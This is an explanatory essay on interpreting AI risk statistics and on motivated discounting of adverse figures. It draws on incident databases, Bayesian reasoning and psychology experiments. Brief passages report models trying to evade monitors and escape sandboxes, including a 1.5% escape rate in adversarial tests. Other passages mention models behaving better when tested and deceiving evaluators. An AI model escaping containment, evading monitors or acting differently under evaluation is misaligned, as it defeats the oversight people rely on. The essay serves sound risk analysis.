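# How AI developers and users respond to evidence that their systems are riskier than they expected

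## Incident counts, incident rates and risk estimates

AI companies, researchers who test AI systems and journalists who cover them publish figures on how often these systems fail or do harm. A figure is adverse if it puts a risk higher than the reader expected. The reader can revise their own estimate, by an amount called the update, or discount the figure, giving it less weight than it would have at face value. Discounting is sometimes right, because many published figures are poor evidence for what they seem to measure, but it can also be a way to avoid bad news. To judge which is happening, one must first know how much the figure could show about the risk.

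The people who read such figures have different roles. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user acts on its output. When a hospital buys a triage program, the software company is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the nurse is the user. One firm can have several of these roles, as OpenAI does by building the models behind ChatGPT and running the service. Researchers sometimes combine the roles too. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) put developers and deployers in a single category when coding 499 publicly reported incidents. It also found that most of those incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a faked video. The harm would therefore often fall on someone other than the person weighing the risk figure.

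### Four kinds of figure

Suppose a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, sometimes deletes files its user wanted to keep. If forty customers reported deletions last month, the incident count is forty, and dividing it by that month's two million sessions gives an incident rate of one in 50,000. If an engineer then gives the agent 1,000 awkward tasks and it deletes such files in 15 of them, its test failure rate is 1.5%. A forecast is the probability of a future event, such as a 10% chance that within a year a deletion will cost some customer more than a million dollars.

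All four can be true of the same agent in the same month, even though the test failure rate is 750 times the incident rate. A gap this large can arise without anyone making a mistake, because the engineer picked tasks that would provoke the fault and customers report only the deletions they notice.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of cases, called the reference class. It doesn't account for what is special about the present case. A firm about to install the coding agent could take its base rate from all sessions or only from sessions in which the agent had permission to delete, and it would get different numbers. People dispute which reference class to use, often with good reason.

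### Tens of thousands, out of how many?

In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to get past a monitor or out of a sandbox (a closed test environment). The report gave no denominator from which to calculate a rate.

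If there were 20,000 incidents, the rate would be 20% over a hundred thousand runs but 2% over a million. The sources put the scale of testing at hundreds of thousands of runs "or more", so the rate could be around 10% or well under 1%. Even that range is unreliable, because the incidents came from real-world use as well as internal tests, while the runs are tests only. The tally also includes failed attempts, and some of the testing was akin to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm. Qualifications like these get lost quickly. Mother Jones, retelling the story, described incidents in which models "bypassed monitors and guardrails" and didn't mention that some attempts had failed.

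Mills does give one actual rate, from the system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) that Anthropic had just published for Claude Opus 5.5. According to the card, the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping. The figure is therefore a usable base rate for runs in which an agent cannot finish its job within the rules, but it should not be multiplied by the number of ordinary sessions. Ordinary users presumably set impossible tasks too, without meaning to.

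Incident counts matter for some purposes. An investigator with 20,000 cases to read has the same amount of work however many runs produced them, and a company whose website an agent has broken into is harmed even if such break-ins are rare. But nobody can tell from the count alone whether one more run is dangerous, or whether this year's model is worse than last year's.

### More harm or more use

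A raw count of incidents can rise because people report more readily, because they use the systems more, or because each use is more likely to go wrong. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes for one type of harm, in which chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users seek support.

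The researchers started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to an estimate of all US chatbot users, which gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's published results for its successive models, they estimated that about 60% of replies in such conversations were undesired until July 2025, falling to about 8% by the last quarter. Multiplying each month's conversations by that month's share of undesired replies gave 2.4 million undesired replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, while harm per conversation, measured as the share of undesired replies, fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

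Over the same two years, the number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public list of AI harms, rose from two to twelve, an apparent sixfold increase. But three of the twelve entries described safety tests, and three others were composite accounts rather than reports of a single case.

The estimate is uncertain. It uses OpenAI's rate of undesired replies in conversations the company called challenging in place of the rate in ordinary use, and it uses OpenAI's numbers in place of every other company's. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty, 59% of the weight fell on "more use, less harm per use", 32% on no classifiable trend and 10% on both rising. This result only modestly favors the first outcome, but it is enough that the sixfold rise should not be read as a sixfold increase in danger.

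People who work on AI risk say they want figures of this kind. Of 44 such professionals who answered a questionnaire from Mengesha and colleagues, 90% rated the project's aims as needed or greatly needed. But the answers of risk specialists are not evidence of how a product team responds to an unfavorable figure. Research on incident counts and rates examines AI systems and the records people keep of them, and does not test whether developers or users change their minds after reading those figures.

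### How the AI Incident Database is made

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is modelled partly on aviation's accident records. Members of the public submit links to articles from the popular, trade and academic press. Each article counts as a report, and all reports on the same event share an incident number. Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, had 18 reports at the time of the paper. By 13 October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

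McGregor meant the AIID to help product managers and engineers find out what can go wrong when someone deploys a system like theirs. A list of examples suits that purpose, but it does not show how often things go wrong. In aviation, that rate can be calculated because airlines record passenger miles, and McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. An equivalent rate for AI would require someone to count the uses that went well, across every kind of system, and newspapers do not report those.

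Reporting bias distorts the count in both directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that people report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, so the list grows with usage whether or not the systems have changed. The same paper expects reporting to fall later, as AI becomes routine and single failures stop being news. Li and colleagues suspect that the list includes too many sensational cases, such as deepfake impersonations. They think it probably misses many faults in design and testing, which companies have little reason to publish, and much of the AI use that employees and students hide.

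How people submit incidents also affects the database's counts. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and that almost all submissions come from English-language articles. McGregor had hoped that the number of reports per incident would show how much interest it aroused, but a single prolific submitter often supplies most of them. One such submitter said they stopped searching when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time.

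Incident counts can also mislead when used to compare companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched incidents to the filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator, found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any of those companies except Alphabet. But OpenAI has one of the largest user bases in the industry, and the paper warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer list for AI agents, warns that none of its counts estimates how common failures are or how risky a vendor is.

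Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where the AIID can be checked against a more reliable record. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles each year. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID with the state's collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had at most four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions, and the two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant correlation. Part of the mismatch is presumably due to scope, since the AIID cases include Tesla cars under human supervision and a few events outside California.

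Abraham and colleagues had mileage data, so they could also calculate a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, raw incident counts stayed flat while incidents per million miles drifted downwards. They take this to suggest that more driving, not more dangerous driving, accounts for the incidents. They may well be right, but with so few incidents the trend is uncertain even with good mileage data. If nothing had changed, a drift of that size would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.27).

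### How many test results are public

Test failure rates avoid some of these problems because whoever runs the test knows how many runs there were, but outsiders seldom see these rates. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters account in The Indian Express, 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. General statements that a company had evaluated a model did not count.

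The 3.6% is itself a rate, so it depends on which models are counted. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic account of the study, adds that 116 of the 857 were research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A developer that publishes tests of its flagship and then releases nine smaller variants would score 10%. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against ranking the companies by their percentages. The study measures only published tests, and the companies may have run others, though unpublished tests are little use to someone outside the company deciding whether to rely on a model. The study also gives no comparable US figure, so it does not show that Chinese firms publish less than American ones, though leading US companies have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major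 models.

### What a clean record allows

A record with no incidents is limited evidence that a system is safe. In 54% of the months that Abraham and colleagues compared, the AIID had no self-driving incident, but companies reported at least one collision to California in each of those months. An empty month in a list based on press reports means that nobody submitted an article. A series of tests without failures is better evidence, because somebody watched each run, but the true failure rate could still be higher than people tend to assume.

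Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent runs. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that the record has not yet made implausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures over a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, a tester would need 300,000 runs without a failure.

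The 0.3% figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The result doesn't show that the system fails 0.3% of the time, or that it never fails. The bound also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If a tester repeats 50 prompts 20 times each, the 1,000 runs may provide little more information than 50 would, in which case the bound is nearer 6%. If a model behaves better when it is being tested, no number of failure-free runs is enough to bound its failure rate in real use. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk, according to The Indian Express.

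### Bayes' rule

How far, then, should a figure move somebody? Bayes' rule gives the answer in principle. The probability of a hypothesis after the evidence equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divided by how likely the evidence was overall:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

A base rate often supplies P(H), the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence, so not knowing the total number of runs can seriously distort a risk estimate. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the runs in which a model tries to break out and 5% of the runs in which it doesn't. With 20,000 attempts in a million runs, the monitor raises 18,000 correct alarms and 49,000 false ones, so about 27% of its alarms are correct. With the same 20,000 attempts in 100,000 runs, it raises only 4,000 false alarms, and about 82% of its alarms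 are correct.

The rule also shows when discounting is justified. Suppose a deployer thinks there is a 20% chance that harm per use has risen this year, then learns that press-reported incidents have doubled. If a doubling had an 80% chance of occurring if harm per use rose, and a 60% chance if it did not, because use and press attention were growing anyway, the deployer should move only from 20% to 25%. If the doubling were instead in a rate per mile based on mandatory reports, and still had an 80% chance if harm per use rose but only a 10% chance if it did not, the deployer should move to 67%.

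These numbers are invented. In real cases people have to guess them, and can choose guesses that suit them. Once chosen, though, the same numbers should be used whether or not reports double. With the numbers for the press count, a year in which reports did not double should lower the deployer's estimate only from 20% to about 11%. A deployer who dismisses a doubling but treats a year without one as proof of safety is using different numbers for the two cases.

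## What makes discounting motivated

A deployer who applies different numbers to good and bad news may be weighing evidence by whether it is welcome. Discounting is motivated when a person gives evidence less weight because its conclusion is unwelcome, and would have given more weight to equally good evidence for a welcome one. When one person reads one report and gives it little weight, an observer can't see their reasons or how they would have treated evidence they never received.

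Writers often confuse unwelcome evidence with unexpected evidence. *Motivated skepticism*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI risk, defines its subject as applying more skepticism to claims you "don't like (or intuitively disbelieve)" than to claims you like. This definition groups dislike, which is no evidence against a claim, with disbelief, which may be very well founded. Someone can also dread a high failure rate while fully expecting it. But the people who build a system usually both expect and want it to be safe, so an adverse figure is both unexpected and unwelcome to them. Most of the dispute over the experiments below comes from this overlap.

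### A worked example

Suppose a developer expects a coding agent to fail once in 10,000 sessions, and holds this belief about as firmly as if they had watched 20,000 sessions and seen two failures. An outside tester then reports 30 failures in 30,000 sessions, or 10 per 10,000. If the developer trusts the tester's sessions as much as their own, they can simply pool the two records:

(2 + 30) / (20,000 + 30,000) = 32 / 50,000 = 6.4 per 10,000

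If they think each of the tester's sessions is worth a tenth of one of their own, the 30 failures in 30,000 count as 3 in 3,000:

(2 + 3) / (20,000 + 3,000) = 5 / 23,000 ≈ 2.2 per 10,000

There is nothing wrong with 2.2 in itself. One-tenth might even be too much if the tester used an outdated version of the agent or counted harmless events as failures. Whether the discount is motivated depends on what the developer would have done if the same tester, using the same methods, had reported no failures.

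| Weight given to the tester's report | Estimate after 30 failures (per 10,000) | Estimate after no failures (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| One-tenth | 2.2 | 0.9 |

If a developer would revise its risk estimate to 2.2 after bad news from a tester and to 0.9 after good news, it distrusts the tester either way. If good news would instead move the estimate to 0.4, the developer trusts the tester ten times as much when the news is good, which is the pattern that suggests motivated discounting.

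The lopsided weights distort the estimate more as reports accumulate. Suppose the tester sends two reports of 30,000 sessions each, one with 30 failures and one with none. Together they show 5 failures per 10,000 sessions, five times what the developer expected. If the developer gives both reports full weight, the estimate rises to 4 per 10,000. If both get one-tenth weight, it rises to about 1.9. But if the bad report gets one-tenth weight and the good report gets full weight, the estimate is 5/53,000, or about 0.94 per 10,000. The developer then thinks the agent is slightly safer than before, even though the evidence was on balance much worse than expected.

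### Five behaviors that look similar

Base-rate neglect is a reasoning error that people make whether or not they like the conclusion. For example, a security engineer who knows that a monitor catches 90% of break-out attempts might conclude from an alarm that an attempt is 90% likely, even though attempts are so rare that most alarms are false. This error leaves the engineer more frightened than the evidence warrants, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for it.

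Justified doubt about a source can produce the same estimate as motivated discounting. A hospital might give almost no weight to a published error rate for its triage program because the researchers tested a version the vendor has since replaced. The discounting is motivated if the hospital would have cited a favorable result for the old version in its annual report, but not if it would have given that result just as little weight.

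People can also avoid the information. A product manager who suspects that a red-team exercise will go badly might schedule it for after the launch, or leave the finished report unread. This may well be motivated, but it isn't discounting, because the manager's estimate stays the same for lack of new evidence to weigh. The remedies also differ, since a better-designed study won't help if the manager doesn't read it.

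What people say publicly about a risk may not reflect what they believe. Suppose a company's spokesperson calls a reported failure rate misleading on the same day that its engineers enter that higher rate in the internal risk register. The company has accepted the evidence and is hiding that it has. An outsider who has only the press statement can't tell this concealment from sincere disbelief, so even plainly self-serving press statements are poor evidence of motivated discounting.

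Finally, someone may estimate the risk correctly and accept it. A start-up might believe that its agent wrongly deletes files in 6.4 sessions per 10,000 and release it anyway, because the files are backed up and customers can restore them in a minute. Critics may object that the customers had no say, but they could object to the decision on those grounds even if everybody agreed on the number. One has to ask the start-up for its estimate to tell whether it accepted the risk or discounted it, because it might have released the agent in either case.

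### Reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

Psychologists have argued since at least the 1970s over whether motivated discounting exists. Skeptics pointed out that people might draw flattering conclusions because they fit what they already believed. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) answered with an account of how wishes could influence people's reasoning without their noticing.

Kunda argues that people can't believe whatever they please. They want to see themselves as objective, so they adopt a welcome conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. To build that case, they search their memory for relevant facts and rules of inference, but they find only some of what they know. Kunda's central premise is that what people want to conclude affects which facts and rules they find. They don't notice this, or realize that with a different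 wish they might have built an equally good case for the opposite view. So people reach welcome conclusions more often than they otherwise would and feel that they have been fair, but they give up a welcome conclusion when they can't find a decent argument for it.

Some of the evidence for the central premise comes from memory experiments. When Kunda and colleagues led people to think that introverts do better academically, they recalled more of their own introverted behavior, and recalled it faster, than people who had been led to favor extraversion. The wish to have the favored trait shifted how people saw themselves, but those who were extraverts at the outset still rated themselves as clearly more extraverted than the introverts did.

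Motivation may also affect which rules of inference people use, including whether they take base rates into account. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope (1987), who gave people a well-known puzzle in which a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run was a green cab. People usually rely on the witness and ignore how common green cabs are. When the experimenters asked them to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, they used the base rate and gave much lower estimates of the company's guilt if green cabs were rare. So people can neglect base rates selectively, remembering to use them when it helps. Kunda cautions that people playing a lawyer may just have thought harder and come across the right rule that way.

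If Kunda is right, a developer can discount an adverse figure without saying anything false. They probably know many reasons why an outside test could overstate failures and many why their own tests could understate them, but the adverse figure brings the first set to mind. Each of those reasons may be correct, in which case colleagues who check them one by one will find nothing wrong. Kunda's account also implies that wishes should have the most effect where the evidence leaves room for argument, as an incident count without a denominator does.

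### What the experiments found

None of the classic experiments involved AI developers or users. The participants were mostly students, with volunteers recruited online in later studies, and the topics were ones such as capital punishment and coffee.

The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated it and describe the original design and results in full. The original team surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. For each study, they first saw a card with only the result, then a longer account of the method, with criticisms and replies. They rated how well each study had been done and how far it had changed their views, on scales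 from −8 to 8.

Supporters of the death penalty gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 for quality and the anti-deterrence study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The experimenters swapped the research designs between students, so a better method can't fully explain either side's ratings. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

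That last result made the experiment famous, but it is the weakest part. When students had seen only the result cards, both groups reported moving in the direction of each study. Supporters moved by 1.3 after the favorable result and by −0.7 after the unfavorable one. The groups drew apart only after the experimenters gave them a set of criticisms. The students also judged their own change of mind. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after, rather than relying on self-reported change, has found that the groups polarize. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens, but infrequently.

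Guess and Coppock's replication, with 118 people online in 2014, found almost the same quality ratings as the original. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points above the other, and opponents rated it 2.8 points below. But the replication was part of a larger experiment that, unlike the 1979 study, randomly varied how much evidence people received for and against deterrence. Comparing the groups showed that both supporters and opponents moved toward the evidence they received. People can apparently call a study poor and still learn from it. An engineer who spends a meeting criticizing a benchmark may likewise leave with a higher estimate of the risk.

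Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, studied when people stop gathering evidence. In one experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. According to the blog Decision Science News, those who disliked the student "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", while the others kept looking for something nice to say. In another experiment, people tested their own saliva with a paper strip that never changed color. Those told that an unchanged strip meant an enzyme deficiency took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to test again, than those told it meant good health. The AI equivalent would be a team that reruns failed safety tests until they pass but doesn't rerun tests that pass the first time.

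The saliva test comes closer than the death penalty study to isolating the effect of what people want to be true, because everyone saw the same blank strip and only its meaning differed. But most people who feel well expect to be well, so the bad result was also more surprising.

Kunda tried to address this problem in a study where men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but only when it described the health risk as serious. Men's views did not differ in this way, though they had presumably heard the same things about coffee. Among people with similar background knowledge, then, only those who would be at risk if the article were right were more doubtful. In a follow-up by Sherman and Kunda (1989), participants read about a study in which caffeine either worsened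 a disease or slowed it. Heavy drinkers doubted the first version and light drinkers the second. The doubters listed fewer strengths in the method and gave lower ratings even to features such as the sample size, although they still rated the strong features above the weak ones.

The caffeine work is the best evidence in Kunda's review that wishes can affect how people judge research, but it is still weak. Kunda concedes that prior beliefs could explain most of the studies, but says the few researchers who tried to rule this out got similar results.

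### The Bayesian objection

Someone with good reason to expect one result should look harder at a report of a different one. Kelly defends this in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) with two versions of a story about Cebes, a companion of Socrates who doubts that the soul is immortal and hears an argument that it is. In one version, Cebes reasons that because the conclusion is false, the argument must be flawed somewhere. In the other, his doubt makes him study the argument closely, and he finds a real equivocation that he would otherwise have missed. Only the first Cebes is being dogmatic, because the flaw the second one found would be just as real if a believer had found it.

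Likewise, a developer of the coding agent who says "our agent doesn't fail that often, so the test is wrong" has given no reason to doubt the test. If the developer goes through the tester's logs and finds a single crash counted 25 times, that is a very good reason, and they should use the corrected total of 6 failures, for an estimate of 1.6 per 10,000, even if they checked the logs because they were annoyed.

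Most participants in the experiments seem to have behaved more like the second Cebes. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. Kelly compares this to normal science, where researchers work hard to explain anomalies but not results that their theory predicts.

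Bayes' rule can justify a very lopsided response. Take again the developer whose belief is worth two failures in 20,000 sessions. If the tester's report is sound, that belief implies that the chance of exactly 30 failures in 30,000 sessions is about one in a million, and the chance of none is 16%. (This spreads the belief over possible failure rates using a gamma distribution, which also yields the pooling formula above.) Suppose the developer thinks that one report in a hundred is faulty, and that a faulty report is equally likely to show any number of failures from 0 to 99. The probability that a report of 30 failures is faulty is then

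(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0000011) ≈ 0.99

and the probability that a report of no failures is faulty is

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.16) ≈ 0.0006

This developer should almost entirely ignore the bad report and accept the good one, even if they have no stake in the agent. Giving unequal weight to good and bad news from the same tester therefore doesn't prove that a developer has a motive.

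But the defense assumes that the developer never doubts their own record. Suppose they allow a 5% chance that their 20,000 sessions were unlike real use and that the true failure rate is 10 per 10,000. The chance that a sound test would find 30 failures is then about 0.36%, thousands of times higher than before. The probability that the report is faulty falls from 99% to about 3%, and the developer's estimate of the failure rate should rise to nearly 10 per 10,000. The numbers are invented, but I think it holds generally that strong confidence justifies strong discounting only if the confidence is well founded, and that a developer who asks whether the tester's sessions were realistic has to ask the same about their own.

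Lord, Ross and Lepper thought people could reasonably give more credit to studies that agree with a well-founded belief, and that the students they studied had gone wrong only if they held their first opinions too firmly. Kelly replies that this makes a person's conclusion depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. The developer who gives one-tenth weight to whatever comes second ends at 2.2 failures per 10,000 if their own record comes first. If the tester's report comes first, the same evidence leads them to 30.2/32,000, or about 9.4 per 10,000. Bayes' rule, properly applied, gives the same answer in either order, because each record can cast doubt on the other.

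Kelly thinks that scrutinizing unwelcome studies more closely can also mislead. A person who looks for flaws only in those studies will collect a skewed set of known flaws, even if every one of them is real. Someone who is unaware of this habit may be reasonable in believing what their evidence supports. Once they learn of it, Kelly argues, they should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited from it. This applies to anyone who has read about these experiments, because they can no longer claim to be unaware of the habit.

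### Designs that can separate wishes from expectations

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experimental designs often fail to separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe. In one, researchers describe the same method to everyone but vary the result, so that some people read a welcome conclusion and others an unwelcome one. In the other, they keep the information the same but attribute it to a friendly or a hostile political party. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because changing the result also changes how well it fits people's prior beliefs, and changing the party may change how much reason they have to trust the source. An experiment that told some engineers that a failure rate came from their own lab, and others that it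 came from a competitor's, would have the same weakness.

A better design varies what people stand to lose while keeping the message and their prior beliefs the same. Kunda's caffeine study approximates this by comparing women with men, but the experimenters did not decide who drank coffee, and heavy coffee drinkers may know or believe different things about it. Experiments on paid roles can go further by randomly assigning what people stand to lose before anyone sees the evidence. If two groups start with the same information and differ only in pay, prior beliefs cannot easily explain a gap in their estimates.

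Researchers can also compare how a developer responds to good and bad news that is equally surprising. To do this, they should include a system the developer expects to be bad. If the developer expects 10 failures per 10,000 and a tester reports almost none, a developer who scrutinizes surprises should go through the logs as carefully as they would after a surprisingly bad result. A developer who checks only the unpleasant surprises is responding to something other than surprise. Studies of how people revise their estimates of risks in their own lives similarly compare responses to news that is better or worse than expected.

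It also helps to ask people to rate a method before they know its result, so that the researcher can measure any later drop in the rating. A drop isn't necessarily suspect, since an astonishing result can be a reason to suspect a fault in the method. There is some evidence that timing also matters for the reasoner. In experiments by Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people showed less bias if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments, but not if they were told afterwards. In another of the experiments, however, accountability made people more likely to be swayed by irrelevant information.

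Outside laboratory experiments, a company rarely gets two matched reports with opposite results. The nearest substitute is to compare how it treats the same evaluator over time. If a developer's engineers accept an evaluator's method for three releases, then reject it as unsound on the fourth, when the failure rate goes up, the change needs an explanation. They may have one, such as a new set of tasks. An outsider without access to their private estimates also can't rule out that they believed the fourth result and disputed it only in public.

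### Motives on the other side

Developers gain from low risk estimates through sales, earlier releases and higher share prices, but other people gain from high ones. Auditors can sell more audits, campaign groups can raise more money, researchers can make a stronger case for grants, and competitors can advertise safer products. Even a developer may benefit from a high estimate of its own model's risk, since a model described as too dangerous to release sounds powerful. Anyone who wants to dismiss an estimate because of its author's interests can therefore usually find an interest to cite.

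Arguments of this kind claim that a person would have held a belief whether or not it was true, so the fact that they hold it is no evidence of its truth. If so, outsiders shouldn't rely on that person's word, but this doesn't show that the belief is false. Kelly gives the example of the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to refute arguments against free will. If Nozick found a real flaw in them, his refutation would be as good as one from somebody who had hoped the arguments would succeed.

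A motive matters most when nobody else can check the claim. If a developer says that unpublished tests contradict an outside report, readers have to trust the developer, so what it stands to gain is relevant. Readers can check the count themselves if the developer publishes the logs and shows that one crash was counted 25 times.

The symmetry test also applies to people who sound the alarm. Suppose an auditor cites the 30 failures in 30,000 sessions as proof that the coding agent is dangerous. If the same test had produced no failures, the auditor might have objected that 30,000 sessions were too few to show anything. But by the rule of three, 30,000 sessions without a failure would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, provided the sessions were independent and resembled real use. That wouldn't prove the agent safe enough for every purpose, but the auditor's view of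 whether the sessions are representative can't depend on whether they contain failures.

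## How far beliefs move when a risk figure is worse than expected

Psychologists usually study responses to bad news by asking people about dangers such as cancer, burglary and car theft. These dangers have known base rates, so an experimenter can tell someone that a risk is higher or lower than they thought and measure how far their estimate moves. The participants were volunteers thinking about their own lives rather than about AI, so the results show how people in general respond to bad news about risks and only suggest how an AI developer might.

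### The belief update task

The standard method is the belief update task, which Tali Sharot and colleagues devised. In the version that Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017) used in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, each participant worked through 80 unpleasant events, with four steps for each:

1. The participant estimates the base rate, meaning how likely the event is for an average person in similar circumstances.
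2. The participant estimates their own lifetime risk.
3. The experimenter shows them a base rate.
4. The participant estimates their own risk again.

The news is good if the base rate is lower than the participant expected and bad if it is higher. The scoring uses three formulas:

estimation error = |expected base rate − base rate shown|

update after good news = first estimate of own risk − second estimate

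update after bad news = second estimate of own risk − first estimate

A positive update therefore always means that the participant moved the way the figure pointed. Suppose a participant expects the same base rate for burglary and for car theft, and thinks their own risk of each is a little below average. They then get good news about burglary and bad news about car theft:

| | Burglary (good news) | Car theft (bad news) |
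|---|---|---|
| Expected base rate | 40% | 40% |
| First estimate of own risk | 30% | 30% |
| Base rate shown | 28% | 52% |
| Estimation error | 12 points | 12 points |
| Second estimate of own risk | 22% | 36% |
| Update | 8 points | 6 points |

The two figures were equally surprising, but the participant's estimate moved two points less after the bad one. A single pair of trials could easily come out this way by chance, so researchers average over dozens.

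Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, gave 32 people a version of the task and found that they revised their estimates of their own risk less after bad news than after good news. Participants remembered good and bad figures equally well, so selective forgetting can't explain the gap. In half the trials they estimated the chance that the event would *not* happen, so a simple preference for lowering numbers probably doesn't explain it either.

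Participants also gave two estimates of the risk to an average person. The asymmetry in these estimates disappeared when Garrett and Sharot sorted the news by the base rate each participant had expected and adjusted for other differences between trials. The most important adjustment was for the number of trials, since participants had received good news about 45 times and bad news about 31 times. An incident rate for an AI product usually describes other people's use of it, so this weaker result may be the closer parallel for most readers. Developers might treat their own product more as people treat their own health, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

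### Can the method create the asymmetry?

Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that the apparent optimism could come from how experimenters sort and score trials. Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*.

The simplest complaint is that the original task could count good news as bad. Suppose a participant thinks that 40% of people like them will be robbed but puts their own risk at 10%, and then learns that the real figure is 30%. The task counted this as bad news because 30% is higher than the participant's own 10%, but it was good news because they had expected 40% for people like them. If they sensibly lowered their own estimate a little, the experimenter would record a failure to learn from bad news. Garrett and Sharot answer that few trials have this problem, and that the asymmetry still appeared in two studies that sorted trials by the base rate participants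 expected.

It is harder to deal with the possibility that a perfectly rational person would also move by different amounts. The participant in the table thinks they are less likely than average to be burgled, perhaps because they own a dog, and they still own the dog after seeing the base rate. Shah and colleagues' calculation holds this personal knowledge fixed while the base rate changes. It expresses the knowledge as a likelihood ratio (LHR), which is the odds of the participant's own risk divided by the odds of the base rate they expected:

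LHR = (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 0.64

The rational second estimate then follows from Bayes' rule:

second estimate = (base rate × LHR) / (base rate × LHR + 1 − base rate)

For the burglary figure of 28% this gives 20%, and for the car theft figure of 52% it gives about 41%. A rational participant would therefore move 10 points on the good news and about 11 on the bad. The participant in the table moved 8 and 6, which is 2 points too few on the good news and about 5 too few on the bad.

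With other numbers, the same formula makes rational people look optimistic. Shah and colleagues simulated 52 people and a base rate of 30%, and made nearly all of these people think that their own risk was below average. If two people with an LHR of 0.7, the average in the simulation, learn that the base rate is 30%, both will put their own risk at 23.1%. The one who expected a base rate of 40% moves down 8.7 points, from 31.8%, and the one who expected 20% moves up 8.2 points, from 14.9%. An experimenter would record more movement on good news, even though wishful thinking affected neither estimate.

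Garrett and Sharot object that real participants aren't like this. Their participants had an average likelihood ratio (LHR) of 1.12, close to 1, where rational people should show no asymmetry. This isn't a very good answer, because the LHR can't fall below 0, so a few values far above 1 can pull up the average. In Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's data, the LHR averaged about 1.55 even though it was below 1 in 56% of trials.

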